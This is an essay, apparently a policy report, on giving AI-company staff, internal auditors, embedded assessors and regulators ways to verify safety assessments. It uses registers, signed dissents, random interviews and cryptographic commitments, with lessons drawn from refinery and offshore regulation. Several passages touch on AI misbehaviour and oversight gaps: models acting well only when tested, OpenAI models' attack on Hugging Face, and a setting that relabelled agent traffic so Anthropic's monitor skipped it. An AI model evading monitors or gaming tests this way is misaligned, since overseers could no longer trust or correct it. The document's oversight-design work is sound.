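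In a 2010 study of 2,600 workers, mainly in oil and gas services, respondents intervened in only 39% of the unsafe acts they saw. They mostly held back because they expected the other person to become angry or defensive, or doubted that they could stop the work. At Richmond, employees became less willing to stop unsafe work between surveys in 2008 and 2010. Workers who won't interrupt a colleague may also be reluctant to challenge a report their managers have signed, although reading a report in private is less confrontational.

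After the fire, Chevron finally inspected every vulnerable component in the unit and found four, out of about 4,600, that were corroding faster than the pipe around them. This supports the specialists' case for a complete inspection, because a sample could easily have missed all four, but it is not evidence about worker access.

Researchers could compare Californian refineries with those in other states before and after 2017, but California introduced several technical reviews at the same time as the new worker rights, so it would be difficult to separate their effects. Researchers could learn more from the refineries' own files, because companies must now record team members' comments on rejected recommendations, along with the final decision. A researcher with access could count how often a comment changed the outcome.

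### What would carry over to an AI developer

The requirement that managers answer each recommendation in writing would be the easiest to apply to AI developers. Suppose a developer's safety team asks for two more weeks of tests before a model is used more widely inside the company. Under a rule like California's for refineries, managers who refused would have to give a permitted reason, and the team could put its objections on file. The record would show whether the assessment had affected the decision. Lawmakers would have to decide whether falling two weeks behind a competitor is a valid reason to refuse or only a cost, which would not be enough by itself.

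The retention rule would also work for AI if developers kept hazard studies for the life of the model instead of the life of the process. Renewing the studies every five years would be far too slow. The federal rule also requires employers to consider the safety effects of most changes to a process before making them, which would suit AI better. A developer could do the same before retraining a model or giving it access to new systems.

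Elected representatives could read documents too sensitive to share with the whole staff. If Anthropic's staff elected even five of the people who read its unredacted risk reports, under confidentiality agreements, management would not choose everyone who checked its work. Britain requires employers to consult workers in non-union workplaces too, so workers can elect representatives without a union. But a union can train representatives and defend them if they anger a manager, and AI engineers without one would have to find that support elsewhere.

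Refinery workers have a personal reason to read a hazard study because they may be standing next to the hazard, whereas a dangerous AI model would mostly hurt people outside the company. Some refinery hazards, such as a leaking pipe, are also easier to recognise than a dangerous model. But the Richmond pipe gave no visible warning for years, and the evidence was in measurements and rejected requests. AI engineers may be better able to understand such records at their own companies than a refinery operator is to assess a metallurgist's report.

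An inspectorate is harder to replace, because the British regulator can refuse a safety case and California's can demand any document that the refinery rule requires. Yet California's regulator made only three planned inspections of the Richmond refinery between 2006 and the fire, totaling 150 inspector hours. Federal refinery inspections of the period lasted roughly 1,000 hours, according to the trade publication ISHN. An AI regulator with as little time as California's would depend heavily on employees to tell it which file to open.

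## Proposals for independent checkers inside AI companies

An engineer who discovers a skipped assessment usually does so while doing other work. Several proposals would make checking for such lapses someone's job. The checker might be an auditor employed by the company, an assessor from an outside organisation working on site, or a government official. Any of them would see far more than a state office that receives a short summary every quarter. These checkers differ most in whom they could tell about a problem.

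### Internal audit

Banks and listed companies commonly have an internal audit unit, which checks whether the company's risk management works. Schuett (2023) argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI developers should set one up too. The head of the unit, the chief audit executive, reports to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee, and not to the chief executive. The auditors take no part in building or launching models, so they don't have to judge their own work.

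Non-executive directors work part-time and rely on managers for information, and managers may tell them what they want to hear. If the chief risk officer reported that a new model posed little risk, the chief audit executive would tell the board how far to trust that report, and might warn that the tests behind it were weak. AI developers' boards need such advice to make important decisions. For example, Anthropic's board must approve changes to the company's safety policy, and OpenAI's board can reverse a launch. Schuett also mentions the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information, but concedes that it is hard to tell what internal audit would have changed.

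Auditors could look for several weaknesses in a developer's safety tests. The company may never have tested for a particular capability, or its laboratory results may be weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. The people who built the model may have run the tests and played down a bad result. Most tests also measure what a model does but not why, so a model that behaved well only when tested could pass.

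Schuett also wants auditors to attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether the company follows its own frontier AI framework. A framework may require a pause when safeguards are inadequate, but a pause is extremely expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to decide the safeguards are good enough.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) worked out the practical details in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They divide the work into three levels.

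| Level | What auditors would test | Main evidence | How quickly findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous capabilities are accurate; whether filters block harmful output | Test results, performance data, interviews with testers | Quickly |
| System | Who can use unreleased models; whether logging, monitoring and incident response work | Logs, system settings, incident records | More slowly |
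| Governance | Whether the right people make launch decisions with the right information; whether the company keeps its safety commitments | Board papers, policies, interviews | Slowest |

Governance audits are the cheapest kind, but they can miss what is happening on the machines. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company. In 2017 it had risk registers and incident policies in writing, but it left known software flaws unrepaired until intruders exploited them.

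The chief audit executive ranks the company's risks and proposes a plan for the coming year, which the board approves. In a sample plan, auditors spend 100 days of staff time in the first quarter on the company's tests of hacking ability. They then report to management and the board. In a sample finding, incident logs don't keep enough of each conversation for investigators to work out what went wrong, and routine deletion has already removed important data. The auditors recommend keeping flagged conversations longer and record management's reply, a deadline and the person responsible.

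An auditor with this much access could answer all four of a checker's questions about a private assessment. She could find the report, compare its date with the account records, check its summary against the raw results, and read the minutes of the meeting that approved the launch. If managers withheld the technical records, professional standards would allow her to offer only "limited assurance", and she should explain why, so that the board would at least know somebody had restricted the audit.

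Companies usually audit even high-risk areas only once a year. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major model releases are roughly 110 days apart, so three releases could pass between audits. They suggest extra reviews, each taking six to eight weeks, after an incident or a sudden change. Auditing everything more often would take time from the safety staff being audited.

Schuett acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent of them. Few people know both auditing and AI, and an auditor recruited from the safety team might have to check controls she had helped design. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who can bring in outside specialists for particular audits. Only the company's own auditors might then see the most sensitive files.

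Internal audit reports to management and the board, so it could tell directors whether their company had skipped an assessment while leaving regulators and the public uncertain. Schuett found no frontier AI company that appeared to have an internal audit unit when he wrote, and most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored contain no commitment to one. But the European Code requires its signatories to make somebody responsible for giving the board assurance about how the company manages systemic risk, and Gomez and colleagues suggest internal audit as one way to do this.

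### Auditors as a contact for whistleblowers

Schuett also suggests that internal audit could receive reports from whistleblowers, although he notes that this is not one of its typical roles. He imagines an engineer who believes a model shows early signs of seeking power. The research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire her if she speaks up. She could go to the auditors, who don't answer to the research lead and can take the matter to the board. Because the auditors work for the same company, she could show them confidential material with less risk of a harmful leak. They could also advise her on what else she might do.

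Anthropic already lets staff send complaints to a board member or an executive. An auditor would have the further advantage of obtaining records without arousing suspicion. If an engineer told her that the safety team had signed an assessment after the launch, she could ask for the logs as part of an ordinary audit, and nobody would need to know about the complaint.

The auditor's advice would be less dependable if the engineer asked whether to go to a regulator, since the auditor's employer might prefer that the engineer didn't. If the board sided with management, the auditor would have nobody else inside the company to tell.

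### Outside assessors with a desk in the building

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get roughly the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as its own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. They usually work in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early examples. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors its internal coding agents. He found that the system missed some agents' work entirely, and Anthropic fixed this within 24 hours of hearing about it. In July and August, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face.

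The second visit showed that "embedded" investigators can still have limited access. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so many records to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which cost about $400,000 and were often unreliable. Since then, Dario Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting an outside team with ongoing access, desks and company laptops. Altman has also promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI.

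Charnock and colleagues want the developer to give assessors access to relevant material by default and a specific reason for any refusal. The assessors would test systems directly, interview staff, attend meetings and read documents, including incident reports and records of how the company decides that a model is safe for internal use. They would stay permanently, because a company's models and safeguards change too quickly for a single visit to provide lasting assurance.

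In return, the assessors would accept strict rules on confidentiality. They might have to use only company laptops, take no copies away and let the company screen their notes. They might also have to wait before taking a job with a competitor. The contract would protect the assessors from being sued over tests within the agreed scope.

Assessors would publish a detailed report at least every quarter and have the final say over its text. The developer could redact sensitive material but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the assessors would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Under a weaker arrangement, the public would learn only that a visit took place and when. Charnock and colleagues warn that people could mistake this for evidence that the company's practices were adequate.

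In practice, developers have had more control than this. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information from the Hugging Face report except an agreed description of the scope and terms. A METR staff member writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that when METR sent several companies a questionnaire about the risk of losing control of their models, lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss all the information. During the three weeks at Anthropic, METR's tester could not tell his own manager how the work was going. Such secrecy protects the company, but it also prevents the assessor from consulting colleagues who might notice a mistake or suggest a better question.

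### Whom an assessor could tell

Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors take their findings first to a senior employee responsible for safety, who must oversee the company's response. If a serious problem remained unresolved, the assessors would take it to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In exceptional cases, they would send a largely unredacted report to a government body. Companies could adopt the first two steps now. Charnock and colleagues expect the third to be hard to establish while assessments are voluntary, because it might make developers less willing to take part.

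Their example of the senior employee is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who helps approve the company's risk reports. An assessor's contract could therefore let the assessor send complaints about a report to someone else, as Anthropic's staff already can.

The contract should also protect individual assessors who report serious risks or wrongdoing to the authorities. Charnock and colleagues want this protection to cover retaliation by both the developer and the assessor's own employer. An evaluation organisation that wants the developer to invite it back has a reason to discipline an assessor who angers the developer. The developer can retaliate without firing anyone, by refusing requests for records or declining to renew the agreement.

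A voluntary agreement is weakest when the findings are likely to be bad. A developer might invite assessors only when it expects a good result, or insist on an exit clause that lets it block publication of the findings, though outsiders would still learn the purpose and dates of the visit. Companies that take part also run legal risks that others avoid. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, an American bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer with a serious problem may therefore reasonably prefer not to have an outsider document it.

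### Greenblatt's case for risk reports

Before either pilot, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had proposed a job for an embedded team. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argued that companies should mainly publish evidence about risk, not an argument that their models are safe. The report would cover safety incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees, and risks the company lacked the evidence to rule out, but it would not have to state how high the overall risk was.

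His main objection to safety cases is that researchers asked to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons why it is. He thinks the pressure to do this is worse because the company will probably go ahead even if they can't make a good case. He also doubts that companies will produce safety cases robust to the risks that worry him most, and thinks the underlying evidence is more useful when experts disagree so much. He doesn't think it's enough to check whether a company follows its own policy either, because current policies are so weak and vague.

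Greenblatt considers the objection that this gives up too much, because developers should have to show that a model is safe and stop if they can't. On this view, evidence will be scarce, and companies can hide it or avoid looking for it. In that situation, describing a company's failure to show safety as "no compelling evidence of danger" makes a reason to pause sound like permission to continue.

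He agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but he expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce bad ones. He doubts that exposing a bad safety case would be enough to make anyone act, and thinks the emphasis could also make employees less likely to look for signs of danger. As a compromise, he suggests that developers announce when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety, and perhaps include a safety case in the risk report so that others can criticise it.

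Much of this reply is a forecast about politics, and he could be wrong. A regulator with the power to block a model might well act on a bad safety case. But employees can find faults more easily in a risk report. If the report is supposed to include every important incident, an engineer who knows of one it omits has found a definite fault. A one-sided safety case is harder to fault, because a safety case is meant to argue for one side.

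Ideally, Greenblatt would have outsiders write the report. They would have no financial conflict of interest, be known to the public by name, and have the access of a full employee without being part of the company's management structure. Where a company has a strong safety team, he isn't sure outsiders would do much better than its own staff. But critics can more easily object when a company turns away a named group than when it chooses a convenient internal team whose members nobody outside knows.

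He also worries that staff might share less if an outsider could see it. Greenblatt guesses that embedded outsiders would leak less than employees do. Even so, a company could rationally expect any evidence of risk it circulated internally to end up in a report that made it look bad. If managers then circulated less, ordinary engineers would also lose access to that evidence and be less able to do their own checking. Charnock and colleagues similarly worry that employees might move sensitive discussions to channels the assessors cannot observe. Visits of three weeks and six days were too short to show whether this would happen under a permanent arrangement.

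### Quarterly checks instead of release checks

Greenblatt proposes that companies report every quarter instead of before each release. Companies are already rushed when they launch a model, so any work they must finish first is likely to be done badly. He also thinks most of the risk comes from internal use, which usually begins long before release.

Greenblatt thinks requiring a report before internal use begins would make the rush worse. He also expects such a requirement to become very complicated as companies train and use models in more varied ways, and to meet more resistance because it would force companies to discuss unreleased products.

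Choosing between a quarterly report and a check at release would have made little difference for Claude Mythos Preview, because the quarterly report would have been due on 31 March 2026, a week before the announcement. But a release check might never happen for Anthropic's unreleased Model 2.

A quarterly report can arrive after a dangerous model is already in use. Greenblatt accepts this if progress is gradual and the company's safeguards would also be adequate for the models it might train in the next six months or so. If AI greatly accelerated research, companies could no longer keep that margin and would have to report more often. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its threshold for automated research, which makes a three-month gap between reports harder to defend.

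### Bills in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the three serious bills on frontier AI before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was with the Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version usefully distinguished two kinds of check. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, an outside reviewer would certify that a large developer had complied with its chosen framework. For a very large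 developer, a licensed verification organisation would also judge whether its internal safety practices were adequate. Anthropic's yearly outside review checks only whether the company followed its procedures, and PwC likewise tested Facebook against the programme its own managers had described.

The July version also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the Secretary could do so only if the danger was an "imminent catastrophic risk". A missing assessment alone would hardly meet that test, but it could lead an official to look for the danger the assessment should have found.

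Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. This requirement would put officials in a strong position to demand evidence, but it would not by itself cover models kept for internal use.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, by stationing government evaluators inside AI companies. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published it only as a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Hashim and colleagues. The White House is moving faster and has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

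Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and would have to tell it about certain imminent risks within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The reporting requirement would make the last of Charnock and colleagues' escalation steps a legal duty, but only for the most serious findings.

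### Access, independence and the ability to tell

| | Internal auditor | Embedded assessor | Government evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | In principle, all records, systems and staff | Comparable to the company's own risk assessors, within an agreed scope | Whatever the law grants |
| Main threat to independence | The company controls her pay and career | Her organisation wants to be invited back | She may want a job in the industry, or face political pressure |
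| Whom she could tell | Management and the board | A senior employee, the board and, after redaction, the public | Her agency, which might have the power to act |
| What could silence her | A board that sides with management | Redaction, an exit clause or loss of access | Secrecy rules, or superiors who ignore her |

Government evaluators already work inside companies in other industries. Charnock and colleagues note that the American nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and that bank examiners have a permanent presence at the largest banks. Certain senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised, because the prospect of a job might make them lenient.

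Suppose each checker discovers that a developer assessed a model two weeks after hundreds of engineers had started using it. The internal auditor could probably establish the dates fastest, but if the board did nothing, she would have no more power than any other employee. The embedded assessor could put the finding in her next public report, unless the contract let the company remove it. The government evaluator could take it to an agency that could order changes, though the public might never learn of it. A company could have all three, and an internal auditor whose board had overruled her might welcome an assessor's request for the same file.

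Each checker would still have thousands of records to choose from, and an engineer could save them weeks by mentioning that the report came late. Charnock and colleagues observe that staff may tell an on-site assessor about concerns they have never raised with management. They list this as one of the developer's worries about sensitive information, and the precautions they describe include escorting assessors and seating them away from unrelated teams. Those precautions would protect trade secrets but also make it harder for the engineer to speak privately with the assessor.

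## What employees can check, and what defeats the check

An engineer can help an assessor only if she knows what the company was required to do and has seen some sign of whether it complied. AI developers are generally required to tell their staff less about this than operators of chemical plants and oil platforms are required to tell their workers.

| Rule | What the company must do | Who can read the result | Who signs or approves | How long the company must keep it | How lapses came to light |
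|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York AI laws | Follow its own published framework; send the state a summary of any assessment of internal use | State officials, in summary only | Nobody has to | No express rule for the assessment itself | OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face; no public finding of a breach |
| European Code | Assess a model fully and report on it by the time it goes on the market | The AI Office | The company approves its own report | Ten years for details of the model and its tests | No public case apparent |
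| Anthropic's policy | Publish a risk report every three to six months | At least 200 staff in full; other regular-clearance staff with few redactions | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | No period stated | Anthropic disclosed late tests and disabled filters |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Test covered models and report on their capabilities | Any employee may request a summary | An advisory group recommends; the chief executive or a delegate decides | No period stated | A watchdog group alleged a breach after a release; OpenAI disputes it |
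| FTC orders on Twitter and Facebook | Run a security or privacy programme and hire an outside assessor | Management and the FTC; others sometimes get redacted copies | The assessor; at Facebook also the chief executive, every quarter | Set by each order | Twitter's former head of security complained; the FTC has published no finding |
| FDA device rule, until 2026 | Audit itself and hold management reviews | Company managers, but not inspectors on routine visits | An executive, if the FDA asked | At least two years, though the exemption may have lifted this | Inspectors could trace corrections, but not findings that managers ignored |
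| US chemical-plant rule | Study hazards every five years; audit compliance every three | Workers and their representatives | The employer certifies the audit | Hazard studies for the life of the process; the two latest audits | Investigators reconstructed Chevron's rejected warnings after the Richmond fire |
| British offshore rules | Win acceptance of a safety case before operating | The regulator and elected safety representatives | The regulator accepts it | A current version while the platform operates | Inspectors found neglected equipment |

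Checkers rarely found these lapses by reading the required document. More often, a company admitted the lapse, a former employee complained about it, or investigators found it after an accident. The last column is a biased sample because it includes only lapses that were discovered. Still, it suggests that a private document is of little use unless somebody can compare it with what happened.

That comparison may come years later, after the company has deleted its files. Where an AI law sets no retention period, other duties may require the company to keep them. New York's Attorney General has invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal. According to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*, a company that reasonably expects her office to investigate may have to preserve documents.

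### Which questions each group can answer

| Question | Ordinary staff | Contributors to the assessment | Auditors with full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company do it? | Yes, if they know what was due | Yes | Yes |
| On time and in full? | Often on time; rarely in full | For their own part | Yes, if the test plan survives |
| Is the record accurate? | Only where it describes their own work | For their own results | Largely, by checking logs and repeating tests |
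| Did it affect the decision? | Only visible effects, such as a delay or a new safeguard | Sometimes | Partly, from minutes and interviews |

In the sample certificate above, the company had to assess the invented Model K before a fifty-first engineer got access. An engineer who compares the date she got access with the date of the report still can't tell whether the safety team ran 22 tests or two. A tester who ran six of the 22 knows whether the report gives those six results correctly, but she may not know whether a colleague ran the other 16 properly or whether the head of research read any of the report.

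People outside the safety team can hold useful evidence too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the staff who would know about different kinds of violation. The paper is about treaties between states, but much of the list also fits a single company. Researchers who worked on a model could notice falsified test results, and staff who manage a computing cluster could notice an undeclared project running on it. If a company hid a data centre, builders, chip and electricity suppliers, and finance and procurement staff might know. A procurement clerk could ask why the company's largest project doesn't appear on any list of assessments.

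An auditor has to test systems as well as read about them. During METR's three weeks at Anthropic, its tester found that changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that the monitoring system never checked it. Charnock and colleagues report METR's view that some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Before that visit, an honest engineer who believed the monitor covered those agents could have signed a statement saying so, and the statement would have been poor evidence of what the monitor did.

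### A register that all staff can see

Most employees never learn which assessments their company owes, so they can't notice a missing one. A register would fix this. It is a list, open to all staff, of every required assessment, with its due date, the person responsible and its status. The invented company's register on 10 April 2027 might look like this:

| Model | Assessment due | Owner | Status |
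|---|---|---|---|
| Model K, version 3 | Before the fifty-first engineer gets access | Ana Ruiz | Signed 15 March; fifty-first engineer 18 March |
| Model K, version 4 (retrained) | Before the fifty-first engineer gets access | Ana Ruiz | Overdue; fifty-first engineer 6 April |
| Model L | None yet; eight users | Tom Hale | Owner confirmed the number of users on 2 April |

The entry for version 4 shows a breach without revealing anything about what the model can do. The entry for Model L serves as a nil return, because Hale has to state why no assessment is due. If the model had 80 users, any of them could contradict him.

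A register that the safety team fills in by hand would omit models the team had forgotten or wanted to hide. The software that grants access should create each entry automatically, perhaps when a model gets its fifth user. It should also keep the old deadline on record whenever somebody changes it, so that nobody can hide an overdue assessment by postponing it.

Anthropic already shares a related document, its Frontier Safety Roadmap, with all full-time employees and publicly grades its own progress against it. But the roadmap lists goals for better safeguards, not assessments that are due, and Anthropic describes those goals as ambitious and subject to change. California's refinery rule comes closer to requiring such a list, since it makes employers name a person and set a date for each safety recommendation they accept.

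The main drawback, as with the certificate, is a loss of secrecy, because a register reveals how many models a company has and roughly when it trained them. Code names would hide some of this. Letting only the people who work on a project see its entry would hide more, but then other employees could not notice a missing assessment.

### Certificates, summaries and dissents

A status of "signed" in the register shows only that someone entered it, so a certificate like the one for Model K should support it. Employees who want to know more could use the register to identify the relevant report and ask for a summary, as OpenAI's employees are allowed to do. The company should have to answer within, say, ten working days, and should have to give the report's date even if it refuses the request.

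A summary can misrepresent a test without containing a false sentence, and often only the person who ran the test will notice. Each contributor could therefore sign their own part of the assessment or attach a written dissent, which managers could answer but not edit. Anthropic already sends internal criticism of its risk reports to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and oil refiners in California must record a safety team's comments when they reject its advice. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing outside assessors' unresolved disagreements with a developer alongside their findings.

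The register could show the number of dissents without their contents. A count of zero is weak evidence of agreement, because contributors may have been too tired, loyal or afraid to object. But a tester who had filed a dissent and then saw a count of zero would know that the register was false. Filed dissents also create legal exposure, because after an accident, lawyers for the injured would ask for them first. Managers who know this may press contributors to settle their objections in conversation instead of filing them.

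### Confidential interviews

All these tools depend on an employee deciding to act. An interview depends less on her initiative, because somebody asks her. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to verify an agreement on AI. Three use hardware, such as sensors attached to chips, and three use people: whistleblower programmes, interviews of personnel and national intelligence. A whistleblower reveals a violation on purpose, but an employee being interviewed might also reveal one by accident, if her account conflicts with a colleague's.

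The elaborate precautions proposed are meant mainly to protect employees from a government that watches its own engineers. The employer would regularly send relevant staff to a building that the verifier controls. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long visit could not identify an informant. Inside, an employee could read her employer's official claims about her own work on a computer that both sides supervise but whose screen neither can see. The verifier would ask only about topics the two sides had agreed on in advance, to limit leaks of secret information.

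A company auditor could use a simpler version, in which she draws 30 names at random from 400 technical staff each quarter and interviews each person alone for 20 minutes. She would ask everyone when they first used the model, whether the certificate matches what they saw, and whether anyone asked them to change or leave out a result. She should draw the names on the morning of the interviews, since Charnock and colleagues warn that a predictable review gives a company time to curate its documents and influence its staff.

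If 20 of the 400 know that an assessment came late, there is about an 80% chance that at least one of them is among the 30. If only three know, the chance falls to 21%. An employee who knows may still lie or say nothing. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of interviews unclear because it depends on how well accomplices can lie. They say better lie detectors would help but decline to recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

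So far, outsiders' questions have mostly been answered by companies as a whole rather than by individual employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI filled in a detailed questionnaire and gave METR more access to private information than earlier evaluations had involved. A private conversation with a randomly chosen engineer would test such answers, but it would also make some staff nervous, and they might censor themselves. Contractors have particular reason to be cautious because California's AI law excludes them from its whistleblower protections (Luskin, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, 2025).

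### Proving that a report has not changed

Suppose a regulator asks in 2028 for a report dated March 2027. The company could have written it last week. A cryptographic commitment rules this out without making the report public. It works like this for Model K:

1. On 15 March 2027 the safety team signs its report and saves the file.
2. A computer generates a salt, which is a secret random number, here 32 bytes long.
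3. The computer runs the report through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any file into a string of 64 characters, called a hash. It joins the salt to that hash and runs the function again. The result is the report's fingerprint.
4. The company posts the fingerprint on its register and sends it to several servers that independent organisations run. Each server notes the time on its own clock and returns a signed receipt.
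5. The company stores the report and the salt, and shows them to nobody who lacks clearance.
6. In 2028 it gives both to the regulator, who repeats the calculation. If anybody has changed so much as a comma, the new fingerprint will not match the one from 2027.

In symbols, with ‖ for joining two strings:

fingerprint = SHA-256(salt ‖ SHA-256(report))

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses this construction with a fixed label added. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that a commitment must be hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the contents, and binding, so that its maker can't later open it to a different text. Without a salt, the commitment might not be hiding. If the only possible texts were "pass" and "fail", anyone could hash both and see which one matched.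 With a secret salt, an outsider would also have to guess the salt from 2^256 possible numbers.

A matching fingerprint shows that this exact document existed by 15 March 2027. It would match even if the team had invented all 22 results the night before, so it does not show that the document is true. It also does not show when the team ran the tests or whether anyone read the report.

A dishonest company could also prepare two reports, one alarming and one calm, register both fingerprints, and later produce whichever suited it. Karamuk and colleagues prevent this by giving each commitment a name, such as "Model K, version 3, internal-use assessment", and having the servers refuse a second commitment under the same name. This defence works if the regulator fixes the name and the servers in advance and at least one server is honest. The register could supply the names. Honest servers also prevent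 backdating, because the company doesn't control their clocks.

The company can make a separate fingerprint for every test file. A tester who has her own file and its salt could check that her results are in the registered set, without seeing anyone else's. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies similar commitments to private declarations about weapons, so that a state can later reveal some fields and keep others hidden. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes committing to a model, so that a company can't pass an audit with one model and then use another. That would be useful inside an AI developer, where engineers retrain models often.

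Karamuk and colleagues' software took only a fifth of a second to commit to 100,000 items. Their method cannot show that a company committed everything it should have, and they leave that to other procedures. If the team abandoned a worrying test and never saved the file, the fingerprints would all still match, but the tester would know that the test was missing from the record.

### How many readers are enough

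Suppose each person who can read a report would disclose a breach with probability 2%, and each decides independently. The chance that all *n* of them stay silent is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one disclosure is

1 − 0.98^*n*

For five readers this is about 10%, and for 200 it is about 98%. The 2% is invented, but the example shows why a company's promise to give a report to 200 people could be worth far more than a promise to give it to five. Large groups are hard to keep quiet, and Baker and colleagues rely on the same idea when they count the people who worked on well-known models. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini.

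Real decisions are not independent, though, because colleagues share information, managers and fears. Imagine that half of all companies have a reporting channel that staff trust, and each reader has a 4% chance of disclosing. In the other half, managers have just fired someone who complained, and nobody would disclose. The average chance is still 2%. With five readers, the chance of a disclosure is about 9%, almost the same as before. With 200, it is about 50%, compared with 98% if decisions were independent. Another thousand readers would barely help, because in half the companies they would all stay silent for the same reason.

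The number of people with access can also affect what each of them does. One of five may feel responsible for raising a concern, while one of 200 may assume that someone more senior has already raised it. People with access to a long report also often don't read it. If only 20 of the 200 read the relevant passage, the chance of a disclosure falls to 33%, even if those 20 decide independently.

Shared influences can also encourage people to speak up. When one respected engineer objects in public, others who had worried privately may join her. The New York Attorney General's invitation could have a similar effect, because thousands of workers would learn on the same day that the office wants to hear from them. A company that wants its 200 readers to provide more than a handful of independent checks should choose them from different teams, under different managers, and assign each a section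 to check.

### Obstacles and their remedies

Compartmentalisation, which limits information to the few staff who need it, makes disclosure less likely because fewer people know about a violation. Baker and colleagues concede that a violator might involve only a small, well-vetted group loyal enough to lie. Yet companies have good reasons to compartmentalise. Anthropic's policy recommends strong internal barriers across the industry once AI can automate research, so that no insider, including the chief executive, can misuse a model. The best remedy is to add a few cleared readers from outside the project whom its managers did not choose, and to keep the register entry visible even when the report is not. Adding readers raises the risk of a leak, which follows the same formula as the chance of disclosure. If each reader had a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of a leak would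 be 0.5% with five readers, about 2.5% with 25 and 18% with 200. A modest number of well-chosen readers may therefore be better than a large group.

Employees can't check whether an assessment influenced a decision if managers make that decision aloud and don't record it. A vice-president can approve wider access in conversation, leaving a good assessment on file but no evidence that it affected the decision. The company could program its access software to refuse more than fifty users until a named manager had entered a decision and a reason. An auditor who attended some of the meetings could tell whether the written reasons resembled the spoken ones. Requiring these entries would slow down urgent work, and some managers would still decide beforehand and type a sentence for the record.

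In the United States, legal privilege generally lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers made to get legal advice. A company might therefore have its lawyers commission a safety assessment and then refuse to show it to anybody. But privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, such as the date of a test or its score. The remedy is for the safety team to write a factual record in the ordinary course of its work, and for the lawyers to give their advice in a separate document. The drawback for the company is that its opponents in court could demand the factual record. Charnock and colleagues note that even sharing board minutes or incident reports with an assessor may expose those documents to compelled disclosure.

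Employees can't check a requirement that is too vague to break, such as a promise to assess models "as appropriate", however much access they have. A precise rule, such as the one for Model K, solves this problem. But people can find ways around precise rules, such as sharing one account among ten engineers, and these rules also turn harmless slips into violations, as happened with Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024. A company could reduce the number of such violations by permitting exceptions, provided that a named person records each one on the register before it happens.

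Employees who know what went wrong may stay quiet because they would lose money by reporting it. If an engineer owns $2 million in shares and expects bad news to cut their price by 5%, an honest report would cost her $100,000. Anthropic bans financial interests for its outside reviewers and everyone above them in their organisation. Applying a similar rule to even a few of the 200 internal readers, perhaps by paying them entirely in cash, would give the report some readers with less to lose. Such readers are scarce, however, and Charnock and colleagues consider it impractical to exclude everyone with past connections to a developer. Baker and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers instead, but only after someone has independently confirmed the claim, because rewards attract false accusations.

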